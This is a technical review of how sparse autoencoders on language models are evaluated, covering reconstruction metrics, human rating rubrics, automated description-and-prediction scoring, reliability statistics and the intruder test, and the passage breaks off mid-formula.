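# Evaluating sparse autoencoders by human ratings, maps of latents and language tasks

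## Sparse autoencoders and the problem of scoring them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few parts, drawn from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, use SAEs mainly on language models. They hope that each part will stand for one concept that a person can name, such as Arabic script or legal terms. The method began to spread in 2023, when several groups applied it to small models. By mid-2024, OpenAI had trained an SAE with 16 million parts on GPT-4. Researchers still disagree about how to judge the results, because nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model represents.

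### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it turns every token into an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that later layers take as input. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, but most neurons don't track a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

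The usual explanation combines two hypotheses. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature (a concept that the model represents) corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors, and an activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. In word vectors, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". Under the superposition hypothesis, the model also represents more features than the space has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the features' directions must overlap.

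In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that this can happen. They trained tiny networks to pass five features through two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles, so the features interfered with each other. If five directions are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and a feature present at strength 1 also registers at 0.31 on each neighbour. A slight negative offset followed by a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) can filter out this interference, provided few features are present at once. On this account, a polysemantic neuron is an axis that many feature directions partly align with.

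Neither hypothesis is proven for large language models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds good support for the weak claim that some concepts have linear directions, but also counterexamples to the strong claim that all do, such as concepts that lie along curves. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition either. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even though there is no superposition.

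Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that a sparse, faithful and readable SAE decomposition would be useful even if the model did part of its computation in some other form.

### What an SAE computes

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a list f of activation values, one for each latent, as the SAE's units are called here to keep them apart from the model's features. The decoder turns the list back into an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

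f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Training sets the matrices W and D and the offsets b and c. Column i of D is the decoder direction of latent i, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The number of latents is the SAE's width, and it usually far exceeds the length of x. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. Some latents may be dead, meaning they never fire. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI study of GPT-4, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% were dead in their largest SAE.

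The basic training loss for one activation vector is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

where m is the width. The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, charges for activity at a price λ that the researcher picks. What researchers want to keep low is L0, the average number of latents that fire on one token, but a count moves in jumps and gives gradient-based training no slope to follow, so the sum of the activation values stands in for it. They also fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise the SAE could shrink all its activation values, lengthen its decoder directions to match, and cut the penalty without becoming any sparser.

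In a toy example, an SAE with five latents encodes an activation with three dimensions, x = (2.3, 1.6, 0.2). For simplicity, c is zero and the encoder detects each latent using its decoder direction, as in the early SAEs of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). Each latent's activation is then the dot product of its direction with x, plus an offset, with negative results set to zero.

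| Latent | Decoder direction | Dot product with x | Offset | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.30 | −1.30 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.60 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.66 | −0.66 | 2.0 |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.12 | −1.50 | 0 |

Two latents fire, so this token contributes 2 to the L0 average. The reconstruction is 1 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.2, 1.6, 0). It differs from x by (0.1, 0, 0.2), so the squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

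The same five directions allow another answer. Latents 1, 2 and 3 with activations 2.3, 1.6 and 0.2 reproduce x exactly, but this requires a third active latent. With λ = 0.1, the two-latent answer has a loss of 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35 and the three-latent answer 0.41, so the sparser answer has the lower loss. With λ = 0.01, the losses are 0.08 and 0.041, and the three-latent answer has the lower loss. The choice of latents to represent x therefore depends on λ, a setting of the training run, and x alone does not determine it. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the general trade-off: a high λ loses information, and a low λ lets so many latents fire that they become hard to interpret.

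The L1 penalty has a side effect, since it charges for strength as well as for number. Suppose one latent should have the value 1, and λ is 1. The loss (1 − f)² + f is lowest at f = 0.5, half the right value. Several of the variants that recur in the literature try to avoid this shrinkage, and they differ mostly in how they hold down the number of active latents:

- ReLU SAEs use the encoder and the L1 penalty given above.
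- Gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced, use one path to decide whether a latent fires and another to set its strength, and penalise only the path that decides.
- JumpReLU SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learn a separate firing threshold for each latent and penalise L0 itself.
- TopK SAEs, the kind that Gao and colleagues trained, keep the k largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero.
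- BatchTopK SAEs, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, spread the same budget over a whole batch of tokens, so that one token may use a single latent and another more than 80.
- Matryoshka SAEs, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest small sets of latents inside larger ones and require each set to reconstruct the input alone, which pushes general concepts into the early latents.

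### Measures of reconstruction

Two measures of reconstruction quality appear in most SAE papers. Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the error of a trivial guess, the average activation vector x̄:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

If the toy error of 0.05 were the average over a large body of text, and the average squared distance of activations from their mean were 1, explained variance would be 1 − 0.05/1 = 0.95.

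Loss recovered is a test of whether the model still works with the SAE in place. Researchers run the language model, replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, and record how much worse it predicts the next token. For scale they also replace the activations with zeros:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

An SAE would score 98% if the model's loss were 2.0 unmodified, 12.0 with zeros and 2.2 with reconstructions. A score this high can be misleading, because zeros damage a model so badly that almost any other replacement scores well by comparison. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%, but with that SAE's reconstructions spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

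A better baseline would fix the scale, but an uninformative SAE could still get perfect scores. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with only one latent firing at a time, because it would have a latent for every possible direction of x. In the toy case, one latent would point exactly along (2.3, 1.6, 0.2) and fire with a value of about 2.81, the length of that vector. L0 would be 1 (the lowest useful value), explained variance would be 1, and loss recovered would be 100%. But the SAE would be a lookup table that gives each activation vector its own label and explains nothing about what different vectors have in common.

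Real SAEs are finite, but they change in the same way as they widen, and Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues describe three forms this takes. A general latent for punctuation may split into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving no general one. Red things and triangles may yield a single "red triangle" latent, because one active latent adds less to the sparsity penalty than two. Or a narrow latent may take over some of the cases that a broad one covered. In SAEs that they trained on a model of children's stories, a version with 300 latents had one that fired on female words and names, including "Lily". In a version with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. Each of these changes can lower L0 while reconstruction stays as good. The toy example may also contain a combined latent, since the direction of latent 4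 is a blend of latents 1 and 2. If the model's true features were 1, 2 and 3, the decomposition that scored best at λ = 0.1 would be the wrong one.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared how well SAEs reconstruct activations with how many of the true features they recover. They built artificial 100-dimensional activation vectors, each combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions, and trained four kinds of SAE on them with the correct width and L0. When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true directions, while the JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Features in a language model are unlikely to be independent random directions, so these percentages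 may not carry over. But explained variance was about the same for all four SAEs even though one had found about five times as many features as the others, so a high score is not enough to show that an SAE has found the true features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for SAEs, treat good reconstruction at a given sparsity as necessary but not sufficient.

### The missing list of features

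Korznikov and colleagues could count recovered features because they had created the features themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also uses known features, on a larger scale. It pairs decoder directions with the known feature directions and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a real language model, the true feature directions are unknown, so there are no such pairs to compare. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) states that quality can be measured against the truth only on synthetic models.

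It is also unclear whether a definitive list of features exists. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and did not commit to any. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. According to Barez and colleagues, even two SAEs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, often share fewer than half of their latents, though the more frequent and clearer ones tend to reappear.

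Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to guide their work and did not find one. They tried the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data together, but SAEs with hundreds of latents active on each token could score better than sparser ones, and the score did not track how interpretable the latents seemed. Instead, they read latents by hand, checked how often latents fired, measured reconstruction error, and used toy models with known answers.

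Later work has relied on three kinds of indirect evidence. The first is human ratings, in which a person reads the texts on which a latent fires and judges whether they share one concept. Because SAEs have so many latents, a language model often does the rating instead. The second is maps and measurements of decoder directions, which researchers use to check whether latents with related meanings lie near one another, or form shapes that match the structure of a subject, such as a circle for the days of the week. The third is language tasks, which researchers use to test whether the latents are useful. They may test whether a few latents are enough to classify a text, or whether steering, which means adding a decoder direction to the model's activations, changes the model's output in the intended way.

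Any of these measures can be used to ask which of two SAEs is better or whether SAEs are useful at all, and the literature sometimes conflates the two questions. Measures can disagree even on the first question. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, reconstruct slightly worse than standard ones but isolate concepts better. Answering the second question requires a comparison with a method that doesn't use SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues report that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several tasks in their own benchmark, which they kept for the sake of coverage. The top-ranked SAE on a task can therefore still do worse than a simpler method. The appropriate baseline also depends on the task. If the concept is known in advance, Barez and colleagues recommend supervised tools such as a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations with labelled examples. They think SAEs are naturally suited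 to exploration, where nobody yet knows which concepts to label.

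## Human ratings of individual latents

To rate a latent, a person reads a page of evidence about it, tries to name its concept and grades how well the name fits. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgement of interpretability. The papers that introduced Gated and JumpReLU SAEs each included a rating study.

### What a rater sees

Most of the page shows the passages where the latent fires most strongly, with the responsible tokens highlighted. To find these passages, a program runs a large body of text through the model and the SAE and records how strongly the latent fires on each token. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a study of SAEs trained on the layers that move information between tokens, raters saw the top 20 passages for each latent.

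Bricken and colleagues had noticed in their earlier work that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning until someone looks beyond the top passages and reads those on which the neurons fire weakly. They therefore divided the range between zero and a latent's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled passages from each.

The page also lists the output tokens that the latent makes more likely. Researchers compute this list by multiplying the latent's decoder direction by the weights between the SAE's layer and the model's output, which gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. For a latent that fires on Arabic script, the highest numbers were for Arabic characters and pieces of them. SAE training uses only the activations at one layer, not the model's output, so the list is a useful check on a name that the rater chose from the passages. The calculation is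 a close approximation in the single-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, but the list is less reliable in deeper models, where later layers can change a latent's effect.

### The 2023 rubric

Bricken and colleagues turned these judgements into a score. The rater first forms an interpretation from the passages and the output tokens, then awards points:

| What the rater judges | Points |
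|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit with the tokens on which the latent fires strongly | 0–5 |
| Fit with the output tokens that the latent promotes | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens do not fit, whether their effects are clearly separate in size from the effects on those that do | 0 or 1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14 rather than 15, because a latent can get the single point in the fourth row only if it lost points in the third. For example, if a latent for Arabic script also slightly promotes a few unrelated tokens, a rater might give it 3, 5, 2, 1 and 3. The total is 14, the same as for a latent that promotes no unrelated tokens.

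One of the authors, Adam Jermyn, scored all 412 activation intervals, which came from 162 latents and neurons, without being told which pages described latents and which described neurons. The median score was 12 for latent intervals and 0 for neuron intervals, so for a typical neuron interval he could not form a hypothesis. The authors considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this threshold very subjective. The scores are not independent, since two or three on average came from the same latent or neuron, but the gap between the medians covers most of the scale.

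The last row of the rubric gives narrower latents more points. A latent for all punctuation would probably score lower than one for commas, even if both names fitted perfectly. The rubric could therefore favour wider SAEs, which have narrower latents, even if those latents are no closer to the model's own features.

### Latents compared with neurons

Jermyn was an author of the paper and had helped to write the rubric. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, instead used crowdworkers, who rated latents and neurons from Pythia-70M, a small language model, on a scale from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6 and randomly chosen latents 52.8. Like Jermyn, the crowdworkers rated latents higher than neurons, but their average for latents was only about the middle of the scale.

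Marks and colleagues also had the crowdworkers rate latents from circuits, which are small sets of latents that account for much of a particular behaviour. To find a circuit for subject-verb agreement, the researchers compared inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For each latent, they estimated how much the relative probability of "is" and "are" would shift if the latent took the value it has on the other input, and they kept the latents with the largest effects. These latents had an average rating of 62.3, and latents from a circuit for classifying people by profession averaged 81.5. Latents that strongly affect the model's output may be clearer than others, but a task built around an obvious concept, such as grammatical number, may also select latents that are easy to name.

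The neurons in such comparisons can be a weak baseline. Marks and colleagues counted any single coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, including coordinates of the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. Researchers have little reason to expect a single coordinate of that vector to mean anything. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, and compared their latents with neurons inside the preceding layers. They inspected 50 random latents and 50 random neurons by hand and found the neurons much harder to interpret, because they typically fired in several unrelated contexts. An automated comparison of 100 of each also found the latents more interpretable.

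The SAEs are also unlikely to have merely copied the model's best neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared the activations of a random sample of latents with those of neurons in all earlier layers, and 82% of the latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron. Bricken and colleagues searched for Arabic script in the 20 passages that most activated each of their model's 512 neurons, and found it in only one passage.

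Neurons can be easy to interpret, however. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained a language model in which only a few neurons can be active at once. The researchers measured interpretability mainly with an automated score, then read the passages that most activated each of 20 random neurons. All 20 neurons responded to one recognisable concept each, such as planning verbs or loud sounds. This sample is too small to rule out that about 14% of the model's neurons are uninterpretable, since a random sample of 20 would then miss all of them about one time in twenty.

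### SAE designs compared with each other

Ratings have distinguished much less clearly between kinds of SAE. In the Gated SAE study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with standard ReLU ones on two language models. For Pythia-2.8B, they trained both designs at 15 places in the model (three sites in each of five layers). Five raters each judged one latent per design at every place, for a total of 150 latents. For Gemma-7B, there were 12 places and seven raters, one of whom did a double share, for a total of 192 latents. The raters saw the latents in random order without knowing the design, and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each latent was interpretable.

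The analysis scored these answers 2, 1 and 0. It paired each Gated latent with the standard latent that the same rater had judged at the same place, so that strict raters and difficult layers affected both designs equally. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The p-value was 0.060, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper concluded that Gated latents were at least comparable to standard ones.

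The JumpReLU study, by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. It used 81 SAEs, covering each design at nine places in the model with L0 near 20, 75 and 150. Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE, giving 405 ratings, or 135 per design. This time the raters saw passages from the full range of activation strengths. The three designs received similar distributions of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No".

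The same designs differed more clearly in reconstruction. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as standard ones for comparable reconstruction, and JumpReLU SAEs consistently reconstructed better than Gated SAEs at equal sparsity. Either these improvements barely change how readable a typical latent is, or the rating studies were too small to detect the change.

### How small a difference the studies could detect

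Suppose that raters judge a share p of latents interpretable, and that a study rates n latents from each of two designs. For an unpaired comparison, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two shares is

margin = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 75, as in the Pythia part of the Gated study, this is 1.96 × √(0.32/75) = 0.128, or about 13 percentage points. If one design scored 80% and the other 70%, the study could not rule out that they were equally good. The same formula gives the margins for other sample sizes:

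| Latents per design | Margin if about 80% are interpretable |
|---|---|
| 30 | 20 points |
| 75 | 13 points |
| 135 (the JumpReLU study) | 9.5 points |
| 492 | 5 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many ratings. Pairing can also reduce the margin when the two latents in a pair tend to get similar labels, but the Gated SAE study was still imprecise. If every label had been "Yes" or "No", its average difference of 0.13 would equal 6.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0 to 13 points. Gated SAEs could therefore be noticeably more interpretable than standard ones or no better. The gap between latents and neurons is much larger, so it shows up even in small samples.

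Larger studies need not be expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a crowdsourced comparison of five methods for writing descriptions of neurons in vision models. Better sampling and statistics reduced its cost from an estimated $108,000 to $720, and one method clearly performed best. The crowdworkers did not rate SAE latents.

### Who rates, and which latents they rate

Researchers who rate their own SAEs may want them to look good. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, two of the authors shared the work of rating 30 random latents from each SAE. They set a fairly high bar for calling a latent interpretable, but expected that they might still be overconfident about a latent that mixed several concepts, or miss an abstract concept that was hard to spot. Blinding only partly helps when latents are compared with neurons, because a rater who expects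 neurons to look messy can often guess which pages describe them. This makes the crowdworkers' ratings valuable. The Gated study had only one rater for each latent, so its labels cannot be used to measure how often two people would agree.

Raters also never see some of the latents. Bricken and colleagues left out 168 dead latents and 292 that fired on less than one example in a million, together 11% of the 4,096 in their main SAE. They report that almost none of the very rare latents made sense. If 80% of the remaining latents were interpretable and none of the excluded ones were, the share for the whole SAE would be 71%. The excluded share can be much larger. In the widest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 65% of the 34 million latents were dead, so a sample of live latents would represent only about a third of the total.

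Excluding dead latents is reasonable if the aim is to understand what the SAE uses, because a latent that never fires adds nothing to any reconstruction. But rare latents do fire, and studies use different cut-offs for calling a latent dead. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens, while the attention study required only 100,000 inputs. A percentage of interpretable latents therefore means little unless the reader knows the rule for excluding latents.

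Random sampling can miss latents that fire very often, because there are so few of them. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues found that latents active on more than 10% of tokens tended to be less interpretable, but that they made up less than 0.06% of an SAE with 131,000 latents, or fewer than 79. A sample of 135 latents will usually contain none of them. Yet 78 such latents would supply about 8 or more of the active latents on an average token. Raters could therefore find nearly every sampled latent clear even though latents they never saw contributed a noticeable part of each reconstruction.

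### Strong and weak activations

A latent is specific if it fires only on its concept. For a few concepts, software can measure this without a rater. Bricken and colleagues used character codes to identify Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic latent fires. This share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% at activations above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, but most of the weakest activations were on something else.

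Character codes cannot identify a concept such as brain science. Templeton and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, from 0 (the concept is irrelevant to the passage) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the highlighted text). Strong activations consistently fitted the proposed concept, but weak ones fitted less well. For example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge fired weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues suggest that weak activations may represent related ideas or low confidence, that the SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, or that the latent's name may be slightly wrong.

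Both groups argue that strong activations matter most because they have the largest effect on the model's output, but weak activations can be far more numerous. The online critique *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the latents were named based on their top examples, and proposes that each interval on a latent's page show the fraction of all activations it contains.

Suppose a latent's activation strengths follow an exponential distribution, with many weak values and few strong ones, and the maximum is ten times the mean. If a researcher divides the range into 11 equal intervals, the lowest contains about 60% of the activations and the top six together contain about 1%. A rater who weighs all intervals equally therefore gives more than half of the weight to that 1%. Equal weighting is sensible for judging a latent's largest effects, but the resulting rating is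 a poor guide to what the latent is doing on a randomly chosen token that activates it.

Specificity also differs from sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present. Suppose a text contains 1,300 tokens in Arabic script, and a latent fires on 1,000 tokens, 810 of them Arabic. Its specificity, in the sense used here, is 810/1,000 = 81%, and its sensitivity is 810/1,300 = 62%. A rater who sees only passages on which the latent fires can judge its specificity but not its sensitivity. The real Arabic latent repeatedly failed to fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent fired. Someone who concluded that a text contained no Arabic because this latent didn't fire could be wrong, even though a rater would call the latent clear.

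### Coffee and coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested how well the results from Claude 3 Sonnet carry over to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. A language model had written the descriptions of the latents. Some latents matched their descriptions, including ones for regret and sadness and for phrases like "would have". Another, for "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly the more closely a sentence related to coffee.

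Several latents did not match their descriptions. One described as "references to coffee" fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it while the model completed a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A latent supposedly for Morocco also fired on "morsel" and "morals". A latent for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on the word "coffee" alone, but did fire after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison. A latent described as relating to climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

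These failures differ in kind. The "coff" latent may be consistent, in which case a rater who saw both "coffee" and "coffin" could name the letter sequence and give the latent a high score. The error would then be in the description. This mistake is easy to make from top passages alone. If 98% of the words that activate the latent strongly were "coffee" and 2% were "coffin", a random set of 20 such passages would contain only "coffee" about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Ronge and colleagues reply that the purpose of SAEs was to find human concepts, and that a latent for a letter sequence falls short of that even if it is named correctly.

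The researchers also tested whether descriptions can distinguish similar latents. Five latents in layer 18 had descriptions involving coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each latent, they chose ten words or phrases that should suit it best, and compared how strongly all five responded after rescaling. The intended latent responded most strongly on only two of the five lists, so the descriptions implied finer distinctions than the latents made.

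Ronge and colleagues chose their examples rather than sampling at random, so their cases do not show how common such failures are. They also used different SAEs and a different model from Anthropic's. Anthropic's best-known latents were chosen examples too. Bricken and colleagues called the latents in their detailed case studies "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". They did not believe that their latents were completely monosemantic, and suspected that weak activations might reflect further meanings. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their four latents were not meant to be representative, that they had struggled to measure sensitivity, and that a latent might stand for something narrower than its page showed.

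Those concessions already cover much of the 2026 critique, including the drinks latent that does not fire on "coffee". They do not fully cover a latent described as "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", which fired strongly on the word "exposure" in a sentence about camera settings. That description failed at high activation, where Anthropic's researchers had found their own interpretations most reliable.

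## The intruder test and the language-model judge

A large SAE has too many latents for people to rate, so most studies use language models to write a description of each latent and test how well the description predicts where the latent fires. The intruder test doesn't use descriptions, and both people and language models can take it.

### Describe, then predict

Automated scoring has three steps. A program runs a large body of text through the model and the SAE and collects passages where a latent fires. A language model, the explainer, is given some of these passages with the active tokens marked and writes a short description of the latent. A second language model, the judge, is given only the description and predicts where the latent will fire in new texts. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's automated interpretability score.

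*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a new penalty for SAE training, includes an example from Gemma 2 2B. The explainer read 15 passages in which a latent fired on words such as "round" and "circular", and wrote that the latent fires on words for round or circular shapes. The judge then received 15 new passages and had to list those that should activate the latent. Five described something round, such as a silver bezel or a crater. Another mentioned the "eleventh round" of a competition, so the judge had to guess whether the latent responds to the word or to the shape.

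Researchers use three main versions of the prediction step:

| Version | What the judge predicts | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly the latent fires on each token | Correlation between predicted and real activations |
| Detection | Whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage | How well the answers separate activating passages from others |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens in a passage are ones that activate the latent | How well the answers separate correct marks from wrong ones |

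Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *FADE* that simulation can take a lot of compute and tends to favour broad descriptions. Detection and fuzzing need only yes-or-no answers.

### When the description is at fault

All three versions score a latent and its description together, so a poor description can make a clear latent look unclear. Puri and colleagues, who study both neurons and latents, give the example of a unit that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "three wins under her belt", but was described only as "belt". If a language model writes new texts about belts, most will be about trouser belts and seat belts, which do not activate the unit.

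A judge that sees only existing passages may miss this problem. The passages that activate the unit do contain the word "belt", and most other passages don't, so the description appears to fit. To locate such faults, Puri and colleagues use four measures:

- Clarity: whether texts written from the description activate the unit more than random texts do.
- Responsiveness: whether activations in existing text are stronger on passages that express the concept than on passages that do not.
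- Purity: whether the strongest activations occur only on passages that express the concept.
- Faithfulness: whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write about the concept more often.

The "belt" description scored low on clarity but high on responsiveness and purity, which suggests that the unit is consistent but the description is too vague. Another description captured its unit's main concept but scored low on purity, which Puri and colleagues take as a sign that the unit has several meanings.

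*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports more extreme cases. One latent in Gemma 2 9B fires on code in the programming language Dart. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, described it as relating to web development or programming instructions. A text written from that description did not activate the latent, while one written from a description that named Dart produced an activation of 135.5, well above the previous recorded maximum of 80.6. In Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5 described a latent as responding to verbs ending in "-s", when its real trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles.

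He and colleagues also measured the overall effect of better descriptions. They trained a language model to write descriptions, using the target latent's activations as feedback. For 300 latents in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they had a language model write ten sentences from each description and counted how many activated the latent to at least half its maximum. The success rate was 21% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions, 39% for GPT-5's and 46% for the trained model's. The latents were the same each time, so the success rate more than doubled without any change to the SAE. More than half of the sentences still failed, and this experiment cannot show how many of those failures are due to the latents.

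### How much the scores change when researchers repeat them

An automated score also depends on which texts the explainer and the judge happen to receive. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 latents per experiment in SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied one part of the process at a time: the body of text, the random draw of passages from it, the model that wrote the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions. They then computed the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. It is 1 if each latent's score stays the same every time, and about 0 if a latent's first score doesn't help predict its second. Values below 0.5 count as poor.

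| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

In each cell, the first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus. Some of the change in scores between bodies of text may be legitimate, since a latent for computer code rarely activates on Wikipedia. But scores were hardly more consistent between two random draws from the same source, where that explanation does not apply. With simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

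Average scores were steadier than individual ones. On Pythia, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text, so a mean over hundreds of latents can be informative even when the individual scores are mostly noise. But for simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation in scores and the SAE design for less than 7%. A researcher who compares two designs using a single draw could easily mistake sampling noise for a difference in quality. The experiments used one judge and one layer per model, so these shares may differ with other judges or layers.

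### Finding the intruder

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) evaluate latents without describing them. They count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that do not, even if nobody can put its meaning into words. Their test adapts a task from research on topic models, in which people look for the word that does not belong in a list.

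For each question, the judge sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. Markers show the active tokens in the four activating passages and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. The four activating passages come from the same decile, or tenth, of the latent's activation range, and the decile varies between questions. A latent's score is the share of questions in which the judge picks the intruder, averaged over the deciles, and guessing would give 20%.

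Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs at four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, with 32 latents active on each token. They took the test themselves on 56 latents, answering 10 to 20 questions for each. They mixed questions about different latents so that they could not easily learn from earlier ones. They picked the intruder 65% of the time overall, and 78% of the time when the four passages came from the highest decile. A third of the latents scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Accuracy was lower on weak activations but still well above chance, so weak activations are not simply noise.

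Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, answered 50 questions on each of the same latents. Its scores ranked the latents much as the human scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. People mostly scored somewhat higher than Claude, which suggests that the model was not using patterns too obscure for people to see. A weak judge is much less useful. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, and its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.64.

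Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that takes less compute, using a small embedding model instead of a large language model. The embedding model turns each passage into a vector, and the score measures whether activating passages lie closer to one another than to other passages. These scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.48. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the embedding model did not process the markers correctly, so that the score compared whole passages instead of the tokens on which the latent fired.

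The human scores are themselves imprecise. With n questions, the standard error at 65% accuracy is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / n)

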